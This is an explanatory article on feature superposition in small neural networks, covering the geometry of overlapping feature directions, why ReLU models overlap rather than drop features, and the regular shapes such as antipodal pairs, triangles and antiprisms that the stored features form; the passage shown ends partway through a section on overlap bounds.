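# Feature superposition in toy models: its geometry, and methods for making features orthogonal

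## What does it mean to hold more features than dimensions?

Feature superposition lets a neural network store more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The properties share overlapping directions, which causes some confusion between them, but the scheme works because few of them occur at the same time. The idea matters mostly to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Listing everything a network represents would be easier if each neuron stood for one property, and superposition is a leading explanation of why neurons often don't. Much of the detailed knowledge about superposition comes from very small networks, especially the one that Elhage, Hume and colleagues built to study it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

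### Features and directions

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of m numbers, called activations. We can treat this list as a point in m-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog".

It is hard to define a feature more precisely. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but that includes arbitrary combinations like "cat plus car". The second counts any property that people can understand, but that would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model learned before any chemist discovered it. The third counts any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the third, but admit that it is slightly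 circular and don't insist on it. This difficulty doesn't arise in a toy model, because the experimenter defines the features.

A feature direction is the arrow in activation space along which the network stores a feature. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed such arrows for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's language model. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, about characters who feel it. They then averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and used emotionally neutral text to clean the result. For fear, this gives an "afraid" arrow. To measure how strongly a new text activates it, they projected the text's activations onto the arrow, which amounts to taking a dot product.

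Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a test in which a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain and only the amount varies. It reports that as the dose becomes life-threatening, the reading on "afraid" rises and the reading on "calm" falls. The wording barely changes, so the readings must depend on something about what the message means.

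A representation is linear if the whole activation vector, which we can call h, is a sum of such arrows, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

h ≈ x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … + x_n W_n

Here x_i is the value of feature i, W_i is its direction, and n is the number of features. It is a hypothesis that real networks work this way, and the evidence is good but patchy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many features that lie along directions, including the sentiment of a film review and the latitude of a city. It also lists exceptions, such as the days of the week, which form a circle in at least two language models. Whether a feature lies along a direction can depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout distinguished white pieces from black ones with only 62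 to 75% accuracy, but it distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

### Room for overlap

A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions at right angles to each other. If each feature has its own direction, the space can hold more than m features only if some of those directions are not exactly at right angles. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, treats two directions as almost orthogonal if the cosine of the angle between them is close enough to zero. A tolerance of 0.1, for instance, allows any angle from about 84 to 96 degrees. With a fixed tolerance, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m.

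Such directions are also easy to find. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever point you pick as the north pole, so two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives their typical cosine as about 1/√m in m dimensions. In the smallest GPT-2 model, which has a width of 768, the cosine would be roughly 0.04, or about two degrees off a right angle.

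Small overlaps still add up if many features are active together, so the scheme also needs sparsity, meaning most features are absent from most inputs. This idea predates its use in interpretability. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied sparse codes for natural images. These codes have more elements than the input has dimensions, so the elements overlap. In 2006 the founding papers of compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, proved that one can recover a long vector exactly from a few linear measurements if most of its entries are zero.

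### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues asked whether ordinary training would produce this kind of overlap. They trained a model to compress n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct the original n.

The input is a list x of n numbers, each of which is one feature. Each x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The activation probability p is therefore 1 − S. With 20 features and S = 0.9, an input has two active features on average. The list represents the activations of an imagined larger network with a separate neuron for each feature.

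The first step compresses the input:

h = Wx

W has m rows and n columns, and column W_i is the direction of feature i. The hidden vector h is therefore a weighted sum of feature directions, so this network has a linear representation by construction.

The second step reads the features back out:

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

Multiplying h by W^T, the transpose of W, takes the dot product of h with each feature direction, as in the "afraid" example. The model adds a learned constant b_i, the bias, to each dot product. The ReLU, a standard activation function, then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

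Training adjusts W and b to make the following loss small, summed over many inputs:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The importance I_i sets how heavily errors on feature i count in the loss. In one of the basic experiments, n is 20, m is 5 and I_i is 0.7^i, so each feature is 30% less important than the one before it. The network then has 100 weights and 20 biases.

Putting the first step into the second shows what each reading contains:

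x'_i = ReLU( ||W_i||² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) splits the formula this way, into a signal term and an interference term. The signal is the feature's own value, scaled by the squared length of its direction. The interference comes from the other active features, each contributing in proportion to the dot product of its direction with the feature's own, so features at right angles don't interfere with each other.

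The ReLU deals with the negative half of the interference. Feature values are never negative, so a negative reading must be an error, and the ReLU corrects it by setting it to zero. Negative interference in feature i's reading therefore does no harm when feature i is absent.

Positive leaks get through, but a negative bias can reduce them. Suppose two directions have a dot product of 0.2 and only the second feature is active, at full strength. The reading for the first feature should be 0 but is 0.2. A bias of −0.2 removes this false signal, but it also lowers every true reading of the first feature by 0.2, so it works better for small leaks than for large ones. When the network drops a feature by setting W_i to zero, the reading depends only on the bias, and the best constant guess is the feature's average value, p/2.

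### Reading the Gram matrix

All the dot products in that formula are entries of one table, the n-by-n Gram matrix W^T W. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work through a small example with three features in two dimensions. Their three directions have length 1 and stand 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, which gives this matrix:

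| | Feature 1 active | Feature 2 active | Feature 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of feature 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Reading of feature 2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Reading of feature 3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

Each column gives the readings, before bias and ReLU, when a single feature is active at strength 1. In the first column, feature 1 correctly reads 1 and the other two read −1/2, which the ReLU turns into zeros. The network therefore recovers the input perfectly without a bias, and it does so for any single active feature at any strength.

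When two features are active, their columns add. Features 1 and 2 together give 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The output shows the right two features, but at half strength. If all three are fully active, the columns cancel and h itself is zero, just as it is when no features are active, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart. How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. With independent features and p = 0.05, two or more of the three are active on fewer than 1% of inputs.

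We can read larger Gram matrices the same way. A diagonal entry is the squared length of a feature's direction, close to 1 if the network stores the feature and 0 if it has dropped it. An off-diagonal entry is the overlap between two features. Ideally, the matrix would be the identity, with every feature stored and none overlapping, but this is impossible with fewer dimensions than features. W^T W has rank at most m, while the n-by-n identity has rank n, so some features must overlap or drop out. In the experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, when the features are always active, the trained network stores only the five most important features, so the matrix has ones on the diagonal for those five and zeros everywhere else.

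There is also a floor on the overlap if the network keeps everything. Shi and colleagues give it for n directions of length 1:

Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

The bound follows from the eigenvalues of W^T W. They sum to n because the diagonal does, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all squared entries in the matrix, and its minimum is n²/m, reached when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves the bound, n²/m − n. For three features in two dimensions the bound is 1.5, and the example above meets it exactly, since its six off-diagonal entries each contribute 1/4.

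### When overlap counts as superposition

Overlap alone is cheap. Anyone can draw a thousand arrows in a plane, and that doesn't mean that the plane stores a thousand usable features. Shi and colleagues therefore take over a definition from Prieto and colleagues that has two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

1. every feature in the set has a direction that is not at right angles to that of at least one other feature in the set, and
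2. a single decoder can recover the value of every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

They measure recovery by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always outputs the feature's average scores 0.

The smallest case has two features in one dimension, at +1 and −1 on the same axis. Let each feature be either 0 or 1, independently, with probability p of being 1. The hidden value is h = x_1 − x_2. A ReLU decoder reads a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2, and it errs only when both are active, which happens with probability p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

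R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.05 this is about 0.95, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.99. The best linear decoder, which can only scale h and add a constant, scores exactly 0.5 however rare the features are. So whether these two features count as in superposition depends on which decoders we allow. A linear probe, the simple readout that researchers often train on a network's activations, can therefore do badly on a feature that is present and usable.

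The gap persists in larger networks. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares the widths needed when up to k of n features are active at once. A width on the order of k log(n/k) is enough with a nonlinear decoder, while a linear decoder needs a width that grows nearly as fast as k². With either decoder, the number of features can be exponential in the width.

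Two features at an acute angle to each other would also satisfy both conditions, even in a space with dimensions to spare. The interesting case is when the recoverable features outnumber the dimensions. Shi and colleagues track this by counting recoverable features per dimension, which can exceed 1 only if features overlap. Elhage and colleagues offer a quicker test, under which a representation is in superposition if W^T W has no inverse. Taken literally, this test is too broad, because W^T W never has an inverse when n is larger than m, even if the network drops the surplus features and stores the rest at right angles. The dropped features therefore have to be excluded first.

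### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity, which is when a neuron responds to several unrelated features. Many neurons are polysemantic. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. Superposition would explain such neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron, but there are other possible explanations.

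A rotation shows why. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents feature 1 along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (0, 1), so that each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves feature 1 to about (0.71, 0.71) and feature 2 to about (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron now holds 0.71 x_1 − 0.71 x_2 and the second holds 0.71 x_1 + 0.71 x_2, so both are polysemantic. But the two directions still have unit length and a dot product of −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so their Gram matrix is still the identity and the features don't interfere.

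Polysemantic neurons can also come from the task itself. The same post describes a network of four neurons that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural method uses the squares of x + y and x − y, so individual neurons respond to both numbers even though the layer has more neurons than features.

In the toy model, rotating the hidden space can change whether a neuron is polysemantic. No activation function acts on h, so rotating all the columns of W together changes the neurons but leaves W^T W, the outputs and the loss the same. Rotation also preserves the angles between feature directions, so it can't remove superposition. It can align features with neurons if the features are already orthogonal, but removing an overlap requires changing the angles between directions or storing fewer features.

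## Why does a small model overlap features instead of dropping them?

A network with fewer dimensions than features can drop some features or store features along overlapping directions, where they interfere with each other. Both reduce accuracy, but overlap usually reduces it less when features are rare. A dropped feature causes an error every time it is active, while well-arranged overlapping features cause errors only when two of them are active together.

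### A linear model gains nothing from overlap

This argument depends on the ReLU, which is easiest to see by taking it away. The linear version of the toy model reads out x' = W^T W x + b. If the features are independent with equal variance, and the bias takes its best value, the expected loss is proportional to

Σ_i I_i (1 − ||W_i||²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

Elhage and colleagues call the first term feature benefit. In this term, a dropped feature, whose direction has length zero, adds its full importance I_i to the loss, and a feature whose direction has length 1 adds nothing. The second term is interference, which grows with the square of each overlap, so negative overlaps raise the loss as much as positive ones of the same size.

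Sparsity changes only the variance of a feature, which is the constant in front of both terms. Greater sparsity therefore reduces the loss from dropping features and the loss from overlapping them by the same factor, so the best linear solution is the same at every level of sparsity.

If every importance is 1, the two terms add up to the sum of the squared entries of W^T W − I. This equals Σ(1 − λ_i)², where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of W^T W. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, and each zero eigenvalue contributes 1, so the loss is at least n − m. A model reaches this minimum by giving m features a dimension each and dropping the rest. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) uses this argument to show that a linear model can't get a lower loss than an orthogonal one by overlapping its features.

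Overlapping features can still give the same loss as dropping one. With three features in two dimensions, dropping one gives a loss of 1. Three directions 120 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 2/3, have overlaps of −1/3. The feature benefit term is then 3 × 1/9 and the interference term is 6 × 1/9, so the total loss is also 1. In *If you're training any type of toy model of superposition*, Linda and Phil found the same tie for inputs with a single active feature. When they trained small linear networks on such inputs with squared error, the directions varied from run to run with no clear pattern.

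When importances are unequal, dropping the least important feature gives a lower loss than overlapping the features. If the third feature has an importance of 0.5, dropping it gives a loss of 0.5, while the 120-degree arrangement gives about 0.83. In general, the lowest possible loss is the sum of the n − m smallest importances, by the Eckart–Young theorem on low-rank approximation. The network reaches this minimum by keeping the m most important features at right angles.

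All of this assumes that features are independent. Prieto and colleagues show that overlap can help a linear network when features are strongly correlated, because one active feature is then evidence for another.

### What the ReLU changes

With the ReLU in place, the loss has no such simple form, but we can split it by the number of active features:

L = (1 − p)^n L_0 + p(1 − p)^{n−1} L_1 + p²(1 − p)^{n−2} L_2 + … + p^n L_n

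Each L_k adds up the loss over every choice of k active features. When p is small, the first two terms dominate. With five features and p = 0.05, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one, and 2% have two or more.

L_0 is the loss on an empty input, and it only penalises positive biases. The one-feature term is

L_1 = Σ_i ∫ I_i (x_i − ReLU(||W_i||² x_i + b_i))² dx_i + Σ_{i≠j} ∫ I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i x_i + b_j)² dx_i

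with each integral running from 0 to 1. The first sum is feature benefit again: how badly the network reads a feature that is active alone. The second is interference: how strongly feature i, active alone, shows up in the reading of an absent feature j.

In the linear model, that second sum contained the square of every overlap. Here the ReLU sets negative readings to zero before they are squared, so with a bias of zero, negative overlap adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active.

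With the previous section's three unit-length directions at 120 degrees, L_0 and L_1 are both exactly zero, so all the loss comes from inputs with two or more active features. The probability of such inputs shrinks like p². If the network drops the third feature instead, it makes an error on every input where that feature is active, and the probability of those inputs shrinks only like p. Overlapping the features therefore gives a lower loss than dropping one when p is small enough, whatever the constant factors are.

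In m dimensions, at most 2m nonzero directions can avoid positive overlaps, so a network that stores more features than that has to tolerate some. A negative bias can cancel the false readings these overlaps cause. It also lowers every true reading, but longer directions can make up for that when a feature is fully active. For example, if two directions have a cosine of 0.2 and each has a squared length of 1.25, their overlap is 0.25, and a bias of −0.25 cancels it. A feature that is fully active alone still reads 1.25 − 0.25 = 1.

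This fix makes weaker values read too low. A feature at 0.5 is read as 0.375, and anything below 0.2 is read as 0. When only one feature is active, the squared error averaged over values between 0 and 1 is about 0.013, compared with 0.333 for a dropped feature. For a general cosine c, the error is c² times the error from dropping the feature, which is 1% of it for a cosine of 0.1 and 25% for a cosine of 0.5.

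### Two features in one dimension

The previous section's example of two on/off features in one dimension lets us compare the losses exactly. The network could store the first feature and always read the second as 0. It then makes an error of 1 whenever the second feature is active, for an expected loss of p. Or it could store them as an antipodal pair. It then misses both features when they are active together and makes no other errors, so the expected loss is 2p². Sharing gives the lower loss when 2p² < p, which means p is below 1/2.

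Shi and colleagues, who work through this example, note that a decoder can do better than reading a dropped feature as 0. Guessing the feature's average value, p, lowers the loss from p to p(1 − p). Compared with this guess, the plain antipodal code has lower loss only when p is below 1/3.

But the antipodal code can use a bias too. A hidden value of 0 means both features are absent or both are present, and a small positive bias makes the output a compromise between the two cases. With the best bias, and directions shortened to match, the code's loss falls to 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²), and the threshold returns to 1/2.

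| p | Drop one, guess 0 | Drop one, guess average | Share, no bias | Share, best bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.320 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

For rare features, these refinements hardly matter. At p = 0.05, sharing is about ten times cheaper whichever way one counts.

A linear decoder gets none of this benefit, since its R² stays at 1/2 for each feature however rare the features are. Half of each feature's variance, p(1 − p), goes unexplained, so the total squared error for the two features is p(1 − p). Dropping one feature and guessing its average gives the same error, so a linear decoder again does no better by overlapping them.

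### Phase diagrams

Importance also affects the choice. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the extra feature has importance I. If the decoder outputs 0 for a dropped feature, the loss is Ip for dropping the extra feature, p for dropping the first, and (1 + I)p² for sharing. With equal importances, sharing gives the lowest loss up to p = 1/2. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing gives the lowest loss only below p = 1/11, because above that the added error on the important feature outweighs the benefit of keeping the unimportant one.

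Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off for their own model, which has two features and one hidden dimension. They varied the extra feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the activation probability from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss, averaged the rest, and recorded whether the extra feature was missing, shared the dimension or occupied it alone. Their features take values between 0 and 1, which favours sharing further. When both features are active, each reading is off by only the smaller of the two values, so for equal importances the expected loss is p/3 if the model drops a feature and p²/3 if the features share the dimension.

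"Toy Models of Superposition" compares the trained models with a calculation that considers only three sets of weights, [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1]. The two diagrams broadly agree. When features are common, increasing the extra feature's importance moves it directly from being ignored to having the dimension to itself. When features are rare, there is a range of importance in between where both features share the dimension.

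The boundaries are sharp. In the calculation, the loss curves of two different solutions cross, so the best weights jump directly from, say, [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Physicists call this a first-order phase change.

Elhage and colleagues repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions. Here they compared four solutions:

- dropping the extra feature
- dropping one of the other two
- pairing the extra feature with one of the others
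- pairing the other two, which leaves the extra feature a dimension of its own

The diagrams again show abrupt changes between strategies, but the calculation leaves out the 120-degree triangle, which is a serious omission. For equally important on/off features, the triangle has a loss of 1.5p² + 1.5p³, against 2p² for an antipodal pair plus a dedicated dimension, so the triangle is better whenever p is below 1/3. The theoretical diagram compares only selected candidates and doesn't establish the best possible solution.

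In a comment published with the paper of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath, then a researcher at DeepMind, worked out the exact expected loss in the two-feature case for all possible weights, leaving out the biases. Many of the minima resemble the three candidates, but in part of the range the best weights change smoothly with sparsity instead of jumping between candidates. This would explain a blurry patch where the three regions of the diagram meet. Some loss surfaces also have two separate minima, and near a transition the better one can be much harder to find in training, which is a good reason to train several models for each point in the diagram.

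McGrath also found a solution that nobody had listed. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be about 0.71 each, so the two features point the same way and each reading is their average. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime.

The missing biases probably explain much of it. Suppose both features are always active and equally important. Without a bias, the loss is 1/3 for dropping one feature, 1/3 for the antipodal pair, and only 1/12 for the confused solution, which uses each feature as a rough estimate of the other. With a bias, the model can drop one feature and output its average instead, which also gives a loss of 1/12.

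### The kurtosis threshold

In these examples, overlap pays when features are rare enough, but "rare enough" has a different value in each. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found a model in which the condition is exact. Their network doesn't reconstruct its input. It has to compute a single number, the weighted sum of squares

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

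where v_i plays the role of importance. The network's own output is ||Wx||² + b, so it too adds up squares, but it has only m of them to work with. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σ_i (||W_i||² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of x_i⁴, which is high when a feature is usually near zero but occasionally large. The two sums are the feature benefit and interference of the linear model, except that their relative weight now depends on the data.

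At κ = 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, both weights equal 2. The loss then has the same form as the linear model's, and the best solution keeps the top m features and drops the others. Above 3, the loss penalizes misrepresenting a feature more than it penalizes interference, so sharing dimensions can reduce the loss. Below 3, each feature either gets a whole dimension or is dropped.

Sparsity raises a feature's kurtosis. If a feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform on an interval centred on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6.

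Scherlis and colleagues explain the result by diminishing returns. They measure the fraction of a dimension each feature occupies, and consider how much the loss would fall if that fraction grew slightly. Above the threshold, each increase reduces the loss by less than the one before, so the model does best by dividing its dimensions among features until the marginal gains are equal. Returns grow instead of diminishing below the threshold, so it is better to give one feature a full dimension before giving any to the next.

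Even above the threshold, very important features get a dimension of their own and very unimportant ones are dropped. Features share dimensions only in a band of importance between these extremes, and the top of the band is (κ − 1)/2 times the bottom. For the sparse uniform features above, this ratio is 17.5 at p = 0.05 and falls to 1 at p = 0.6, where the band disappears.

The number 3 is specific to this model, but the broader pattern seems to hold in others. Scherlis and colleagues trained their own model and Elhage and colleagues' model with three activation functions, namely squaring, the ReLU and the GeLU (a smooth relative of the ReLU). In all cases, they found that features jump sharply from being ignored to having their own dimension at mild sparsity, and that there is a region where features share dimensions at higher sparsity.

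In the reconstruction model, however, large parts of the sharing region consist of features that occupy almost exactly half a dimension, as in an antipodal pair, while in the sum-of-squares model the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies changes steadily. With six features in three dimensions, the reconstruction model also kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest, which the sum-of-squares model never did.

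### Ten thousand features

At a larger scale, a network drops some features and overlaps others, though the small cases might suggest that it does only one or the other. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the ReLU model with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features in *Emergent phases of superposition*, and varied the width. In one set of runs, an average of 50 features were active per input.

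In narrow models, some features had directions of substantial length and others had directions of almost zero length, even though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The stored features always outnumbered the dimensions, so these models both overlapped some features and dropped others. As the width grew, the models dropped fewer features and eventually none.

The reason is again the difference between p and p². The loss from dropping features grows in proportion to the number of active features. The loss from overlapping them grows roughly with the square of that number, because when more features are active, there are more values to recover and more noise in each. But a wider model reduces only the loss from overlap. Guo and colleagues estimate that overlapping becomes better than dropping at a width of about E log(n/E) times a constant of order one, where E is the average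 number of active features and n is the total number of features. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the formula gives about 265 before that constant. Their trained models follow the predicted scaling.

### Is the ReLU necessary?

Overlap can also reduce the loss with nonlinear functions other than the ReLU. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and used features that are symmetric around zero. Cubing leaves a reading of 1 unchanged but shrinks a false reading of 0.1 to 0.001, whatever its sign. They measured how far a network can reduce the loss below that of always outputting zero. If the network has m dimensions and each feature is active with probability p, a linear or orthogonal network can achieve a reduction of order pm. With the power q, the reduction is of order pm^q when p is no more than about 1/m^q. For the cube and ten dimensions,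 that is like storing on the order of 1,000 features instead of 10, up to constants that the proof doesn't determine. For less sparse features, their upper and lower bounds don't match.

Changing the loss function can have a similar effect without any nonlinearity in the network. Linda and Phil trained linear networks on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, and the directions spread out in a consistent pattern. The fourth power weights one large error far more heavily than several small ones. With three features in two dimensions and one active, dropping a feature gives an average loss of 1/3, as it did with squared error, but the loss for the 120-degree arrangement falls from 1/3 to 1/27. The claim that linear models don't use superposition therefore depends partly on the use of squared error.

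Roe and Goldstein, in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, changed the loss more drastically. Their linear network compresses 100 features into two dimensions. Each training example has one target feature, with a value between 0 and 1, and the others can appear as background with values of at most 0.1. The loss counts only the error on the target. In one experiment, each background feature had a 95% chance of being present. When they activated one feature at a time after training, the correct output was the highest for 31 of the 100 features. When they trained without background features, this number rose above 50. They worked on this for only about 30 hours and say they are not confident in the findings.

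A reader of the post objected that this loss makes the task unrealistically easy. The loss omits interference on absent features, the term in the decomposition above that keeps a linear model from overlapping features. With so many directions in a plane, any active feature also produces strong false readings for its neighbours, which an ordinary reconstruction loss would penalise heavily. One of the post's authors conceded that the experiment works only because the loss selects the target, but replied that real networks may have effective ways of handling interference. Such a network would still need a way to distinguish the active feature from its neighbours, as the ReLU and bias do in the original toy model.

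## Which shapes do equal, independent features form?

Elhage and colleagues trained their ReLU model on independent features that were equally important and equally rare, and found that the stored features formed a handful of regular shapes. They used 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, set every importance to 1, and varied the sparsity.

The first step was to estimate how many features each trained model stored. The squared length of a feature's direction is close to 1 if the model stores the feature and close to 0 if it drops it, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing the number of dimensions, m, by this sum gives the number of dimensions per feature.

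As features become rarer and the model packs more of them in, this number falls but levels off at 1 and again at 1/2. At 1/2, the 30 dimensions hold about 60 features, arranged in antipodal pairs, and the model drops the other 340. The pairs persist over a wide range of sparsity. The exact sizes hardly affect this pattern, since doubling m doubles the number of stored features, and changing n makes little difference as long as n is much larger than m.

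### Feature dimensionality

An average can hide a mixture of shapes, so Elhage and colleagues also measured each feature separately. They defined the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = ||W_i||² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the model stores the feature, and the denominator measures how much all the features together use the line along which it lies. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature counts as 0. Scherlis and colleagues call the same quantity capacity.

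For directions of length 1, D_i is 1 divided by a sum of squared cosines:

- In an antipodal pair, the other feature has a cosine of −1, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- In a triangle, both of the others have a cosine of −1/2, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.
- In a tetrahedron, which has four directions in three dimensions, the other three have a cosine of −1/3, so D_i = 1/(1 + 3/9) = 3/4.
- In a pentagon, two of the others have a cosine of 0.31 and two have −0.81, so D_i = 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5.

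When Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of every feature, the points clustered at these four fractions, at 0, and at 3/8. The value 3/8 comes from the square antiprism, in which eight features share three dimensions. Its shape is like a cube with the top face turned by 45 degrees.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule that all these fractions follow. If g directions of length 1 are spread evenly over d dimensions, each has a dimensionality of d/g. "Evenly" means that the squared dot products of the g directions with a unit vector add up to the same total wherever that vector points. Mathematicians call such a set of directions a tight frame.

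Lengthening all the directions by the same factor doesn't change the features' dimensionalities, but many tiny overlaps can. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 10,000 very rare features and only two hidden dimensions. Given enough data, it stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. The five had dimensionalities well below 2/5, probably because the small leftover directions of the other 9,995 added up in the denominator.

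### A fixed budget of dimensions

The dimensionalities of all the features add up to at most m, and some arrangements total less. For example, two features in a plane at 60 degrees to each other have a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 each, for a total of 1.6. At right angles, each would have a dimensionality of 1, for a total of 2.

Ivanov and colleagues prove the bound with the m-by-m matrix F = WW^T. The denominator of D_i can be written in terms of F, which gives

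D_i = ||W_i||⁴ / (W_i^T F W_i)

The pseudo-inverse of F, written F⁺, inverts F on the space that the feature directions span. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ||W_i||⁴ is at most (W_i^T F W_i)(W_i^T F⁺ W_i), so D_i is at most W_i^T F⁺ W_i. Over all features, these upper limits sum to the trace of F⁺F, which equals the rank of W and is therefore at most m.

The two sides are equal only if every W_i is an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors of F with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so if a model uses its full budget, its features must fall into groups that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces. Within each group, the features form a tight frame. Scherlis and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that these arrangements, and no others, use the full budget.

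Trained models come close to it. Ivanov and colleagues ran 3,200 experiments with 1,024 equal features, widths from 16 to 512 and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The dimensionalities added up to approximately m throughout. The total fell slightly short at high sparsity, where a few features did not settle into a single group.

### Points that repel each other

Several of the shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to place electrons on a sphere so that their repulsion energy is as low as possible. Three electrons form a triangle around the equator, four form a tetrahedron, and eight form a square antiprism.

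Elhage and colleagues derived the connection from the loss on inputs with one active feature. Suppose that every stored feature has a direction of length 1 and that the biases are zero. The feature benefit term is then constant, and what remains is proportional to

Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i · W_j)²

This is a repulsion energy for points on a sphere, but unusually, points more than 90 degrees apart don't repel each other.

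This energy is lower for the antiprism than for a cube. Both shapes have eight corners that form a tight frame in three dimensions, so each feature has a dimensionality of 3/8 in either shape. Each corner of a cube has three neighbours at a cosine of 1/3, so the squared positive overlaps add up to 0.33 per feature. In the antiprism, each corner has two neighbours at a cosine of 1/3 and two at about 0.14, for a total of 0.26.

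With five electrons, the solution is a triangular bipyramid, which has a triangle around the equator and one point at each pole. Elhage and colleagues found features with dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2, which are the values for the triangle and for the pair at the poles. The triangle and the pair lie in orthogonal subspaces, so they don't interfere with each other, and together they use 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3 dimensions. The plot has no cluster at 3/5, the dimensionality each feature would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally.

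Geometers call a shape built this way a tegum product. The octahedron is another example, since it consists of three antipodal pairs at right angles. Elhage and colleagues suggest that large solutions may often be tegum products of small ones, which would explain why a model with 30 dimensions contains shapes that need only one, two or three.

### Why the shapes stay small

If the model avoids positive overlaps, each pair, triangle or tetrahedron must be at right angles to every feature outside it. The directions in each of these shapes add up to zero, so their dot products with any outside feature also add up to zero. Since none of these dot products is positive, all of them must be zero.

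Pentagons and antiprisms contain positive overlaps, so the argument doesn't cover them. Elhage and colleagues give a more general reason, that small groups limit how many features can interfere at once. Suppose 60 features share 30 dimensions and p is 0.05. If they form pairs, an active feature is interfered with only when its partner is also active, which happens 5% of the time. If every feature overlapped all the others, at least one of the other 59 would be active about 95% of the time.

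Scherlis and colleagues point to another advantage of separate groups: the directions in one group can be longer or shorter independently of those in other groups. In one large group that uses its full budget, the length of each direction is tied to the feature's dimensionality. Being able to vary lengths between groups seems to help in the reconstruction model, but it gives no benefit under their own sum-of-squares objective, where all the features that share dimensions form one large group.

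Group size also affects interpretability. With many small groups, a suitable rotation can make each neuron respond to only a few features, but this is impossible with one large group.

### Limits on total overlap

The first section showed that the total squared overlap between n unit vectors in m dimensions is at least n(n − m)/m, with equality exactly when the vectors form a tight frame. A pentagon has five features in two dimensions, so its bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. It meets this bound because each feature's squared overlaps with the other four add up to 0.19 + 1.31 = 1.5.

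A related result, the Welch bound, concerns the worst pair. Shi and colleagues state it as

max |W_i · W_j| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

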